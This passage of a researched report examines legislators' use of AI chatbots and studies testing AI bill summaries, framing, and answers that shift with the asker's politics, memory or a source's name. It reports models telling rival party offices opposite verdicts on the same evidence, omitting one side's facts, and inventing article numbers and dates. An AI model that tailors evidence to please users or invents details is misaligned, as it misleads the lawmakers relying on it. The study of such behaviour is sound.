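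British MPs disagree about whether to use AI in their work. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* described a trial of Copilot in summer 2025 for summarising reports and correspondence. Luke Evans, a Conservative in the trial, supported those uses but said he would worry about anyone who used AI to "outsource either opinions or ideas". Noah Law, a Labour MP, used ChatGPT as a research tool and found that checking its output could take longer than working without it. Charlotte Nichols, also Labour, did not use AI in her own work.

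PoliticsHome also counted the phrase "I rise to speak", which one MP considers a sign of ChatGPT. It appeared 601 times in the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same period of 2024 and 227 in 2023. The 2024 figure is low partly because a general election interrupted Parliament that summer. The increase since 2023 is large, but some of it may come from MPs picking up the phrase from one another.

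Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day with AI chatbots, particularly Claude. He gives the chatbot unstructured thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the reply and asks again, usually four or five times. But when AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom-of-information request for the prompts he had written as minister, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role. Both statements could be true if the ministry counts using a chatbot to think as private use. Freedom-of-information law would then not cover the use most likely to influence policy.

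### Why offices use it anyway

Lawmakers have good reasons to use these tools. The Washington Examiner reported that long bills often reach members of Congress only hours before a vote, and an imperfect summary may be better than none. Fedorchak says AI saves her office "dozens and dozens of hours" a week. The press secretary who was looking for TV stations estimates that it saves her three or four hours. These estimates could both be right, since a House office can have up to 18 permanent staff, but nobody timed the work.

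AI can also make lawmakers less dependent on people with an interest in the outcome. Priestley uses it to check lobbyists' claims during committee hearings and says she has caught some of them lying. Before, she might have had to trust them or wait until after the hearing to check.

Congress also has to oversee an executive branch with far more staff. The Committee on House Administration (2024) argued that AI could help Congress match the agencies' capabilities. People familiar with House operations told the Post that this was one reason for adopting AI quickly, because the Trump administration had been pushing it throughout the government. If an agency can use AI to produce a 200-page justification in an afternoon, a committee with four aides will struggle to examine it without AI.

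Extra work elsewhere offsets some of the time saved. Marci Harris, who runs the POPVOX Foundation, says lobbyists and constituents now use AI to send offices longer and more detailed material. The House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft bills, spends longer fixing AI-written drafts than it would take to write them from scratch, according to a person who has advised the office. Requests to the office rose 5.7% over 13 months, too little to be good evidence of a surge. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* cautions against relying on a widely quoted 72% rise, which covered only the first 60 days of this Congress.

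The companies that sell these tools also have a stake in the laws Congress writes about AI. OpenAI spent $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic spent nearly $1.6 million. OpenAI has helped train senior congressional staff to use ChatGPT, and in 2025 several AI companies offered the House their products for $1. None of this is evidence that their models give slanted answers about AI regulation. When Priestley asked a model about the harms of AI, she was surprised that it gave her evidence that AI was risky.

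### Whether AI has changed a decision

Researchers would need to see what a member's office asked a chatbot, what it answered and what the member thought beforehand to trace its influence on a vote. They can rarely get even the questions. New Scientist used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. The seven prompts included questions about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious". The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, so reporters can't use it to request a member's prompts.

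Decker looked for an effect in the bills themselves, using Claude to rate their ideology on five scales. AI-written statements in the Congressional Record were more socially progressive within both parties, but substantive bills showed no such difference. Decker concludes that AI has not influenced legislation so far. The result counts against a large ideological shift in the bills members introduce, but it can't rule out smaller effects, since a bill may stay equally conservative or liberal while its sponsor overlooks a cheaper option. Legislative Counsel's lawyers may also have rewritten AI drafts before they were run through the detector.

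Some people have claimed that the Trump administration used a chatbot to set the tariffs it announced on dozens of countries in April 2025, but this remains unproven. Observers worked out that the rates followed a simple formula, which divided the US trade deficit with a country by US imports from that country and then halved the result. If a poor country sold Americans $100 million of clothing and bought $10 million of goods in return, the formula would give a tariff of 45%. Several chatbots gave much the same method when people asked them how to fix trade deficits, with a warning that it was too simple.

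Officials may have taken the formula from a chatbot and ignored the warning. They may equally have devised it themselves, since it only requires dividing one published number by another. AlgorithmWatch, which uses the case to illustrate the danger, concedes that a chatbot's involvement can't be proved. The match shows that a chatbot could have supplied the formula, but confirming this would require the officials' prompts or early drafts.

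## Tests of AI-written summaries and briefs

Lawmakers' offices rarely disclose what they ask chatbots, but researchers can give a model similar tasks and grade the results. Most grade for accuracy, while assessing framing and omission requires other methods.

### The Congressional Research Service trial

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes the bill summaries on Congress.gov, the public website for federal legislation. By May 2026 members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current Congress, FedScoop reported, and CRS had 12 people to summarise them, or over 1,100 bills each. Thousands of bills get their summaries late or not at all. In October 2024 the Committee on House Administration urged CRS to make AI summaries a priority.

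CRS ran its trial with LC Labs, the Library of Congress's group for technical experiments. They tested six models on about 1,000 bills, and CRS staff reviewed 3,000 of the summaries for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. According to Newlen's *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request* (2026), less than 3% were acceptable. Six models summarising every bill would have produced about 6,000 summaries, so either some models saw only some of the bills or staff reviewed only part of the output.

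CRS director Karen Donfried told a House hearing in June 2026 that summarizing a bill is harder than it looks, because the summary has to explain how the bill would change existing law. A bill may repeal section 9 of an earlier act without describing that section, so a model has to look up the act to summarize the change. In 2024, CRS checked examples of summaries that Politico had generated for its subscribers. Newlen said in FedScoop that they "did not pass the test".

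Accounts of the trial's dates conflict. First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match* reports that Donfried's written testimony placed the tests in fiscal 2024, which ended that September, and that CRS used free versions of popular products. FedScoop reported that the testing took two years. The earlier date fits the Committee on House Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023), which shows that LC Labs was already experimenting with bill summaries in October 2023. Either way, the models were older than those staff use now, and AI has improved so much since 2024 that the 3% figure is a poor guide to current models.

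CRS plans a new comparison in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. It will cover ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, and will take 12 months, according to Legis1, a congressional information service. Suppliers will probably replace some of the models before the testing ends. CRS also wants to use AI for individual steps in writing summaries, such as identifying which bills are heading for a floor vote. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that training a model on legislative data would depend on funding for a new AI platform. The Library has asked Congress for $5.4 million to build one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

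### What a 3% pass rate means

The overall figure doesn't show which standards the summaries failed, and First Branch Forecast complains that CRS has explained little about how it ran the tests. If each summary independently had a 41% chance of meeting each of the four standards, 2.8% would meet all four. About the same share would pass if every summary were objective but 97% contained a factual error. Steering would be a serious concern in the first case but not in the second.

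CRS also judged drafts by whether they were ready to publish, so a good draft with one wrong date would fail. That is the right standard for a public website that lawmakers trust. For clearing a backlog, a more useful measure would be how long an analyst takes to correct an AI draft compared with writing a summary from scratch, but the reported figures don't include that.

A low pass rate was a good reason not to publish those models' summaries, but it is weak evidence of steering because random errors mislead readers in no particular direction. Such errors may even protect readers from slant, since people who keep finding mistakes stop trusting the source. A pass rate of 97% wouldn't rule out steering either, unless the reviewers had checked for important omissions as carefully as for wrong numbers.

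### Romanian bills and invented reasons

Lucau and Voicu tested whether models could explain why someone had proposed a bill. They gave each model a description of the legal changes in 15 Romanian bills, on subjects such as labour law and criminal law, and asked it to write the most likely official memorandum justifying each bill. Six models, all released in 2024 or 2025, each wrote five versions per bill, for a total of 450. Another AI model then compared each version with the real memorandum and scored it from 1 to 5 for coverage of the arguments, agreement on facts and overall closeness.

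Two versions of GPT-5 and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 4.63 or 4.64 for closeness, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.00. Claude Haiku scored 4.45 for covering the arguments but only 4.09 for facts, because it often identified the right kind of argument and then supported it with an invented article number or a wrong date. Someone who knew Romanian politics but not the text of the laws could easily miss these errors.

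The models did best on procedural changes and on bills that put European Union directives into national law, with an average closeness of 4.53, and worst on a bill that set aside money for a particular religious institution, at 3.93. This is probably because the reasons for an EU directive appear in documents across the continent, while the reasons for favouring one institution may appear only in the sponsor's memorandum.

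The results show invented content, but none of the scores measured political lean, so the study can't establish Lucau and Voicu's view that invention is a bigger danger than ideology. The memorandum is also the sponsor's case for the bill, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would score 5 while giving a legislator only one side. Adding the best objection to a briefing would not raise its score.

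The task also encouraged invention, because the models had to guess reasons that nobody had given them. A staffer who asks a chatbot why a bill exists is asking it to do the same. The study probably overstates how much a model would invent when a staffer uploads the memorandum and asks for a summary, which is an easier task.

The AI judge was generous and not very discriminating. It never gave a score below 3, and it gave one Llama model a 4 for argument coverage 97% of the time. It also tended to score longer answers higher (a correlation of 0.56), and the three leading models wrote roughly twice as much as the others. Some of the gap in scores between the two groups may therefore be due to length.

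George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) describes a smaller American test. Researchers used ChatGPT and Grok to analyze the FoRGED Act, a bill to overhaul how the US military buys equipment. The models compared it with earlier reforms, predicted legal challenges and wrote plain-language summaries. The university calls the results promising, but one bill is too few to estimate an error rate, and the predictions of legal challenges can't be checked until someone sues.

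Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* warns that people who compare two chatbots' answers mostly judge their style and learn little about which summary is more accurate. Asking staff which chatbot's briefing they prefer would therefore be a poor test of accuracy.

### Two accurate summaries of one bill

Suppose a bill on lead in drinking water has five provisions:

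- Water companies must replace the lead pipes they own.
- They must finish within ten years.
- They may add up to $4 a month to household bills to pay for it.
- Companies with fewer than 3,000 customers are exempt.
- Section 9 of an earlier act is repealed, which would end a $50 million-a-year grant that helps poorer households replace lead pipes on their own land.

Two tools summarise it.

> **Summary A:** The bill tackles lead in drinking water. Water companies must replace their lead pipes within ten years and may recover the cost through a charge of no more than $4 a month. Companies with fewer than 3,000 customers are exempt.

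> **Summary B:** The bill lets water companies raise household bills by up to $4 a month and scraps a $50 million-a-year grant that helps poorer households replace their own lead pipes. All but the smallest companies would have to replace the pipes they own.

Both summaries are accurate. Summary A opens with the purpose and Summary B with the price. In A the companies "recover the cost" and in B they "raise household bills", though both phrases describe the same $4. Each covers four of the five provisions, so a test that counted provisions would score them equally. Summary B leaves out the ten-year deadline, which might matter to a member who thinks that is too long.

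Summary A's omission is probably worse. Its reader would expect the bill to remove lead from most people's water, but a poor family would still have a lead pipe between the street and the kitchen and no longer get a grant to replace it. A model could also easily make this omission, because the bill doesn't mention the grant by name.

### How researchers measure framing

Researchers need a method that can compare thousands of pairs of summaries like these. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) used BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence summary written by a human. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the story through a recognisable interpretation, for instance by assigning blame, using evaluative words or leaving something out. One human summary reported a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model's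 summary of the same article described a country "hit by a growing scandal".

Pastorino and Moosavi collected 15,499 summaries from 27 systems. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each one was framed, and a human expert labelled 320 of them as a check. The expert agreed with 77.8% of the jury's "framed" verdicts, and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had cleared. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two rates to correct the jury's totals. If the jury marks 60 out of 100 summaries as framed, the corrected rate is

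(60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163) / 100 ≈ 53%.

Journalists framed about half of their summaries of political news, and nearly all the more capable models exceeded that rate. On health and science, the journalists' rate was 31%, which many of the larger models also exceeded. These rates make it unreasonable to expect a model to frame none of its summaries, but congressional researchers are probably a better standard for a briefing tool than journalists, who have to attract readers.

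Framing rates were roughly 8 to 19 percentage points lower for the models that developers had given extra training on this same collection of BBC summaries. A legislature might get a similar benefit by training a model on its research service's past work. However, the correction applies the same two error rates to every model, so if the jury tends to misclassify fluent prose as framing, the corrected rates will be too high for models that write more fluently.

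The 27 systems are also old, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, and their summaries come from research published in 2024. Some of the weakest systems had low framing rates only because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. The benchmark also can't show whether a system consistently leans one way, because its yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish hostile from favourable framing.

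*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether AI summaries changed the direction of the original text, but only in terms of tone. A classifier labelled 1,000 broadcast interviews, and a model's summary of each, as positive, negative or neutral. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and three small open ones, all from 2024 or earlier. Between 22% and 26% of the summaries had a different tone from the interview.

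Most of these changes were mild and went both ways. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 11.2% of the summaries presented a negative interview as neutral, while 8.6% presented a neutral one as negative. For every model, complete reversals between positive and negative made up less than 1%. A lawmaker who read hundreds of such summaries would get a distorted picture of many individual interviews, but little overall bias toward positive or negative.

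Alessa and colleagues looked for uneven coverage by splitting each interview into thirds and measuring how closely the summary's wording matched each part. About 4–6% of summaries matched the opening markedly more closely than the middle. The same pattern could do more harm in summaries of bills, where repeals and expiry dates often come near the end.

Legislatures would need to apply some of the remedies with care. One gives each third of the text equal space in the summary, which could mean a long account of a bill's definitions. Another makes the model less likely to use negative words. That could keep a summary of an interview from being unduly negative, but a briefing on a failing programme should include some negative words.

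These numbers should not be applied to current models. In another part of the study, the models had to judge whether a news report and its negated version were each true. Random guessing gets both right a quarter of the time. One of the Llama models got both right 26% of the time for news from before its training ended, and 21% of the time for later news.

The methods will outlast the numbers, though each has a blind spot. They would probably treat the two lead-pipe summaries like this:

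| Check | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Are the statements accurate? | Yes | Yes |
| How many provisions does it cover? | Four of five | Four of five |
| What is its tone? | Neutral or positive | Negative |
| Is it framed? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover the bill's last section? | No | Yes |

Only the last check finds the missing grant, and only because the grant's repeal happens to be at the end of the bill. A more reliable method is for a subject expert to list, before reading any summary, the facts that could change a member's vote, and then check whether each summary includes them. This takes expert time for every bill, which is presumably why researchers prefer measures that software can calculate.

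### Why better accuracy could let more steering through

Staff have less reason to check a summary when they don't expect to find mistakes. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to check a summary against the bill, and an error that slips through takes the office three hours to fix. Checking then saves time only if more than one summary in nine contains an error. The office would save time by checking every summary from a model that makes errors in 20% of them, but would lose time by checking summaries from a model that makes errors in 1%.

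Checking a summary's figures against the bill also catches some omissions. Suppose an error-prone model and an accurate model each produce 100 summaries, 20 of which omit something that would have changed the member's mind. Staffers open the bill to check the error-prone model's figures and notice half of these omissions, so 10 misleading summaries reach the member. Nobody opens the bill to check the accurate model's figures, so all 20 misleading summaries reach the member.

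A more accurate model might well leave out less too, but in this example it would have to halve its omissions for the member to be no worse off. Results from the older models are mixed on whether framing improves with capability. Pastorino and Moosavi found that more capable systems generally framed more than weaker ones, but that larger models within the same family framed slightly less.

Lucau and Voicu describe a "competence trap", in which an answer with the structure and vocabulary of an official memorandum discourages the reader from looking further. They suggest testing this on legislative staff, since they graded texts but did not test readers. Experiments on other people who receive AI advice give some idea of how readers react.

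The CRS plan to use AI for separate steps would avoid much of this problem as long as an analyst still reads each bill. Individual offices may not have anyone to do that. The Committee on House Administration praised a tool built by Representative Keith Self's team that summarises bills, recommends floor strategies and costs less than a dollar to run. An office that used twenty minutes of a staffer's time to check each summary would spend several times as much on checking as on the tool.

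## Tests of whether answers change with the person asking

Most accuracy tests put each question to a model once, so they can't show whether another lawmaker would have received a different answer. Researchers have checked for this with swap tests, which vary the asker's party, stated opinion and choice of words. Nearly every model tested this way adapts its answers to the asker, though some do so far more than others. However, many of these tests ask for an opinion, while an office that wants a briefing usually asks about evidence.

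### How training rewards agreement

In alignment training, developers commonly use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in one of Anthropic's data sets were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs.

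In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show how training can turn a mild preference of this kind into a strong habit. In their account, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to one, where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developer pushes the chatbot towards high scores.

Suppose a chatbot initially agrees with a user's mistaken belief 40% of the time and corrects it 60% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the usual statistical model of such choices, the agreeing answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The chatbot agrees half the time at β = 1 and 69% of the time at β = 3.

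The same training changes a chatbot much less if it already has a firm answer. If it starts out agreeing 2% of the time, β = 3 raises the figure to about 6%. Models are more likely to have firm answers about the date of a law than about whether the law was wise. A preference for agreement should therefore most distort answers to contested policy questions, which are the ones lawmakers want advice on.

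Sycophancy isn't inevitable. If raters prefer corrections, the same training process makes a chatbot more willing to correct people. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty for agreement that developers could subtract from the reward to stop training from increasing sycophancy. Companies can also withdraw a sycophantic model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. But millions of users could see that flattery, and a slight bias in how a chatbot weighs evidence would probably attract fewer complaints.

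### What memory adds

A chatbot can adapt its answers only to the information it has about the user, and memory features add to that information. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe how the main chatbots save facts and preferences from past conversations as short notes, then typically add them to the system prompt in later conversations. If a staffer mentions in March that the member opposes congestion charges, that note may be in the prompt when the staffer asks a neutral question about traffic in June.

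Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how real conversation histories affect models' answers. They had 38 American college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, asking an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then gave these histories, or short profiles drawn from them, to several models and asked for advice about personal disputes. They counted an answer as agreeable if it found no fault with the user.

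User profiles increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The newest model in the test, GPT-5.1, showed no significant change. Agreement rose by 15% for Llama 4 Scout even when the added conversation was synthetic and had nothing to do with the user, so some of the effect may come from long conversations in general.

Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. The shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A model could probably infer a congressional office's views more easily than a student's, because a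 member's party is public and most of the office's questions are about politics.

Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models stored notes about a user's beliefs, followed by a question that called for an objective answer. The median model failed in 97% of cases. But the researchers had searched for combinations of notes and questions that made other models fail, and kept the most effective ones. The figure shows that almost any of these models can fail this way, but it is weak evidence of how often they do so in ordinary use.

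An AI agent's memory can also preserve a user's mistake. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines agents that write their own notes. Such an agent may accept a user's claim, save it, and rely on the note in a later chat that has no access to the original discussion. If a staffer wrongly told an agent that few low earners drive to work, the agent could repeat the claim months later as an established fact.

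### Two German offices and one hearing

AlgorithmWatch obtained the opposite verdicts on AI regulation with a prompt in which a policy analyst preparing a parliamentary committee hearing asks the model to answer emails from two party offices. The office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, worries that dominant companies will entrench their power without strong rules. The office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, worries that sweeping rules will burden firms that can't afford compliance departments. Both offices want to know what the evidence most strongly supports.

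The model's reply to Esken's office was that the evidence supported strong regulation overall, while its reply to Merz's office was that the evidence supported caution. Both conclusions were labelled "medium" confidence. If "medium" means a probability above 50%, the probabilities of these rival positions add up to more than 100%. The reversal occurred even though both emails included a statement that the office wanted to be evidence-based and acknowledge uncertainties.

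The prompt asked for replies that were "maximally helpful to this recipient", which encouraged the model to please. The tests were small, and the reversal did not always recur. In some cases the chatbot pointed out that the request assumed a particular conclusion. The example shows that a plausible request can reverse a verdict on evidence, but larger experiments are needed to estimate how often this happens and identify which details cause it.

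### Loaded words and stated politics

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) provide some of that evidence in *Framing the Narrative*, using a set of tests called POLI-SHIFT. They tested ten models on ten contentious topics, including immigration, abortion and climate policy, in the United States, Britain and Australia. Seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The other three were closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though none was its maker's flagship.

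The first test changed only the politically loaded words in a question. One version might say "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants". This change reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones.

Those averages combine two quite different formats:

| Format | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 24.0% | 7.3% |
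| Free text | 9.8% | 1.2% |

Briefings are free text, so the second row is more relevant to a legislature. It is also less certain, because AI judges had to decide which side each answer took, and the open-weight figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge. Individual products also differed widely from the averages. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

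Chance may explain some of the reversals, since several models occasionally contradicted themselves when they answered the same question again. But it can't explain why, in all ten models, the average answer moved towards the side whose wording the question used.

Loaded assumptions changed the answers more than loaded words did, as when one question mentioned pressure on public services and another mentioned migrants' contribution to growth. Across all topics, opposing assumptions moved answers apart by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for wording. Some of this difference is reasonable, because an answer should address the issues the question raises. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish answers that engage with an assumption from answers that adopt it.

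The researchers also gave models a short biography of the user. The open-weight models' answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points, compared with 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. This test used only multiple-choice questions, and Claude Haiku initially refused to answer 17.9% of those that came with a biography.

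A staffer can fairly easily leave the member's party out of a question. Wording the question neutrally is harder, because people who hear a term all day at work may stop noticing that it is partisan.

### Who the user is and what the user thinks

AlgorithmWatch's emails revealed a party and an opinion together. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately on 13 models, using 450 American policy dilemmas. Each dilemma came with a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air-quality standards led to a 22% rise in new renewable-energy investment and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance spending.

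The models commented on the news item when it appeared alone, with a description of the user's political group, with a first-person opinion from the user, or with both. Three AI judges then scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

All 13 models' answers moved towards the views they associated with the user's group, even though the user had not expressed any. Kimi K2.5's answers to right-leaning and left-leaning groups were 15.8 points apart, while Mistral Small 3.2's were only 4.0 apart. The ranking was very different when users stated an opinion. Llama 3.3 was among the models least affected by identity, but its answers moved 10.3 points towards the user's opinion. Kimi's moved 5.2 points the other way, leaning left when the user leaned right.

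Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of sensitivity was −0.76, so some of the models that stereotype users most would pass a test that varied only the user's opinion. Thirteen models are too few to establish that the two sensitivities are negatively correlated in general, but enough to show that a tester has to check both.

Stating both the asker's identity and opinion shifted answers by less than the sum of the shifts from stating each alone. The combined shifts averaged 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, whereas the separate shifts added up to 6.6 to 10.5. The combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two separate shifts. An office that removes its opinion from a question but still mentions its party may therefore reduce sycophancy less than it expects.

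The judges also looked for specific faults in the comments:

| What the prompt included | Treated one side as the only defensible one | Left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| News item only | 18% | 9% |
| User's political group | 30% | 20% |
| User's opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

The last column matters most for briefing. A lawmaker who reads about the 22% rise in investment but not the 12% rise in compliance spending has an incomplete picture, whatever their politics. Comments based only on identity had fewer obvious faults than those based on opinion, but they still leaned towards the user's group, which a user who had never stated a view would have little reason to suspect.

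These figures probably overstate what would happen with a plain request for a summary, because Fu and colleagues asked the models to "provide an opinion" and told them they were writing for a user with the given background. When people scored 100 of the comments, their scores correlated only moderately with the AI judges' (0.63).

Fu and colleagues assigned five of the models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona in the system prompt. The persona changed where a model's answers started, but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user could move them. Giving a tool a moderate persona may therefore not solve the problem. An instruction to ignore the user's politics might work better, since a model with a centrist persona can still agree with its users.

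### One argument under several names

Briefing tools also process documents that name their authors, and those names can affect how a model rates an argument. AlgorithmWatch had a model score the strength of a short argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. The argument scored 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, part of the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same text to the Swiss Energy Foundation. The model's output gave the reason that the foundation, which it described as a consistent opponent of nuclear power, was very unlikely to have made such an argument.

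*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) gives the full record of this test. Michele Loi, a philosopher who co-wrote AlgorithmWatch's article, ran it on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. With no name attached, the argument scored 0.72. If the names were the only cause, the institute's name raised the score by 0.06 and the foundation's lowered it by 0.14. But the model gave all seven ratings in one conversation and could compare each with the one before, which may also have affected the scores. In a German version of the test, the same model rated the case for nuclear power 0.75 under every name. Eight of Loi's 26 runs produced identical scores throughout, and Loi has withdrawn several broader claims based on them.

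Loi then ran a larger preregistered study, which obtained each rating in a separate request. On GPT-6 Sol, an argument about national security averaged 0.64 under the name of College Republicans and 0.36 under that of CODEPINK, an anti-war group. The gap depended on the combination of name and argument, not on a general bias against CODEPINK, since a civil-rights argument scored 0.74 under CODEPINK's name and 0.72 under that of College Republicans. GPT-4o's equivalent effects were below 0.05 on every pair tested.

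*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) collected 192,000 ratings by having four models judge 4,800 statements under ten labels. Loi recounts that one of them, DeepSeek Reasoner, gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement without a label and none when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government.

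Prestigious names can also make bad claims more persuasive to AI systems. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), four models moved slightly towards clearly false claims when the claims carried the World Health Organization's name. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested AI tools that search for sources and write reports. The tools adopted misleading claims 61.0% of the time from high-authority sources and 46.2% from low-authority ones. Format mattered even more: the tools adopted 61.0% of misleading claims that looked like research papers and 37.5% of those that looked like posts. A lobby group could therefore make such a tool more likely to adopt a misleading claim by formatting it as a research paper.

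### When a source should count

Loi argues that hiding authors' names from the model, the obvious remedy, would discard useful information. Much of what reaches a lawmaker is testimony, which, unlike a mathematical proof, the reader can't check directly. If a trade body says its members privately expect a rule to cost £20 million, it matters whether the trade body has been honest before and what it gains from a high figure.

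Knowing who makes an argument can also strengthen it. The theory of expert advice predicts that a warning from someone who usually favours a proposal deserves extra attention. Similarly, an anti-nuclear group that endorsed nuclear power would risk losing supporters, so its endorsement would be informative. However, the model's score for the Swiss Energy Foundation, an anti-nuclear group, fell.

The model had good reason to doubt the attribution, because AlgorithmWatch had attached the foundation's name to an argument the foundation had not made, as part of the test. The mistake was to lower the score for the argument's strength because of that doubt. Loi would have a model assess separately how good the reasoning and evidence are, how credible the source is on the subject, and whether the source really said it. A useful briefing would rate the case for nuclear power on its merits, warn that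 the attribution looks wrong, and add that it would be significant if the foundation had really changed its position.

Many arguments combine claims that can be judged on inspection with claims that must be taken partly on trust. The nuclear argument includes the claim that France's electricity produces far lower emissions than Switzerland's, which anyone can check against published data, whoever makes the claim. The credibility of a forecast of what new reactors would cost depends more on the forecaster's expertise and record. Loi wants models to show which parts they judged on inspection and which they took on trust, so that readers can disagree.

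Loi does not want developers to turn this into a fixed bonus for unexpected views. The consequences of breaking ranks differ between organisations, and a lobby group can stage a concession to look honest. A model may also rely on a stereotype of a group's beliefs instead of the group's published record. These are good objections to an automatic adjustment, but not to reporting the three judgements separately, which would have made the 0.58 much less misleading.

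### Good service and distorted evidence

A good adviser considers who is asking. A member who cares most about air quality should get different advice about a congestion charge from one who cares most about low-paid drivers, but their priorities don't change what the charge is likely to do.

Suppose a charge has a 60% chance of cutting traffic substantially, and both members put its drawbacks at 5 points. The first member values the cut at 10 points, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1, and the member should support the charge. The second values it at 7 points, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 7 − 5 = −0.8, and the member should oppose it. A tool that gives them opposite recommendations has tailored its advice correctly.

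Suppose the tool tells the first member that the chance of success is 80% and the second that it is 40%. The recommendations stay the same, but the tool has distorted the evidence. Both members will be too confident, and they will argue in committee about a fact they should agree on. Comparing the recommendations alone would not reveal this, so a swap test must also compare the probabilities, findings and levels of confidence behind them.

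By this standard, the replies to Esken's and Merz's offices were distorted. The question in the prompt was which position the evidence supported better overall, and the answer shouldn't depend on who receives it. The model could properly have given each office more information about its own concern, since strong AI rules could both restrain dominant companies and burden small ones.

Most of the POLI-SHIFT results are harder to classify, because questions such as whether a government should admit more migrants depend partly on values. A model that leans towards the user's values on such a question has not necessarily misstated any evidence, though it may still be a poor adviser to someone who wanted an independent view. The omissions in Fu and colleagues' tests are clearer evidence of distortion, because the models were given facts for both sides and more often left out one side's facts when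 they had information about the user's politics.

A tool's choice of which facts to include is harder to judge, because whether an omission matters depends on the member's goals. A member who opposes new spending but wants to protect poor households would still need to know about the grant that the lead-pipe bill ends, so leaving it out because the member dislikes subsidies would be a mistake.

Offices also sometimes want one-sided material, such as the best case for a bill the member has already decided to support. Asking a chatbot for this is fine if everyone who reads the result knows it is one-sided. But the memo could mislead a colleague who later finds it in a shared folder and takes it for neutral background.

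Researchers have begun to test both whether models use memory when it helps and whether memory makes them sycophantic. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) checks whether a model ignores, limits, updates or uses a stored fact as the task requires. Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 questions for which the stored notes were useful, so that a model couldn't do well by ignoring all its notes. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of the 18 models they tested, but Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful notes. Results on the two tasks were only weakly related, so an office that finds a tool good at remembering its priorities still knows very little about whether the tool distorts evidence to fit them.

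## Slant that is the same for every user

The company behind an AI tool can give it a fixed slant through its training, its system prompt or the documents it retrieves. Governments and outside groups can also influence some of these, occasionally without meaning to.

### Training text and later training

Most chatbots that researchers have tested lean somewhat left, and later training seems to be part of the reason. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions also trained to follow instructions. In all three model families, the instruction-trained versions were further left. The base models were near neutral, but their answers were often poor and easily swayed by the wording of the prompt. One small Llama model leaned moderately left when the prompt asked for an opinion and strongly right when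 the prompt included "please respond".

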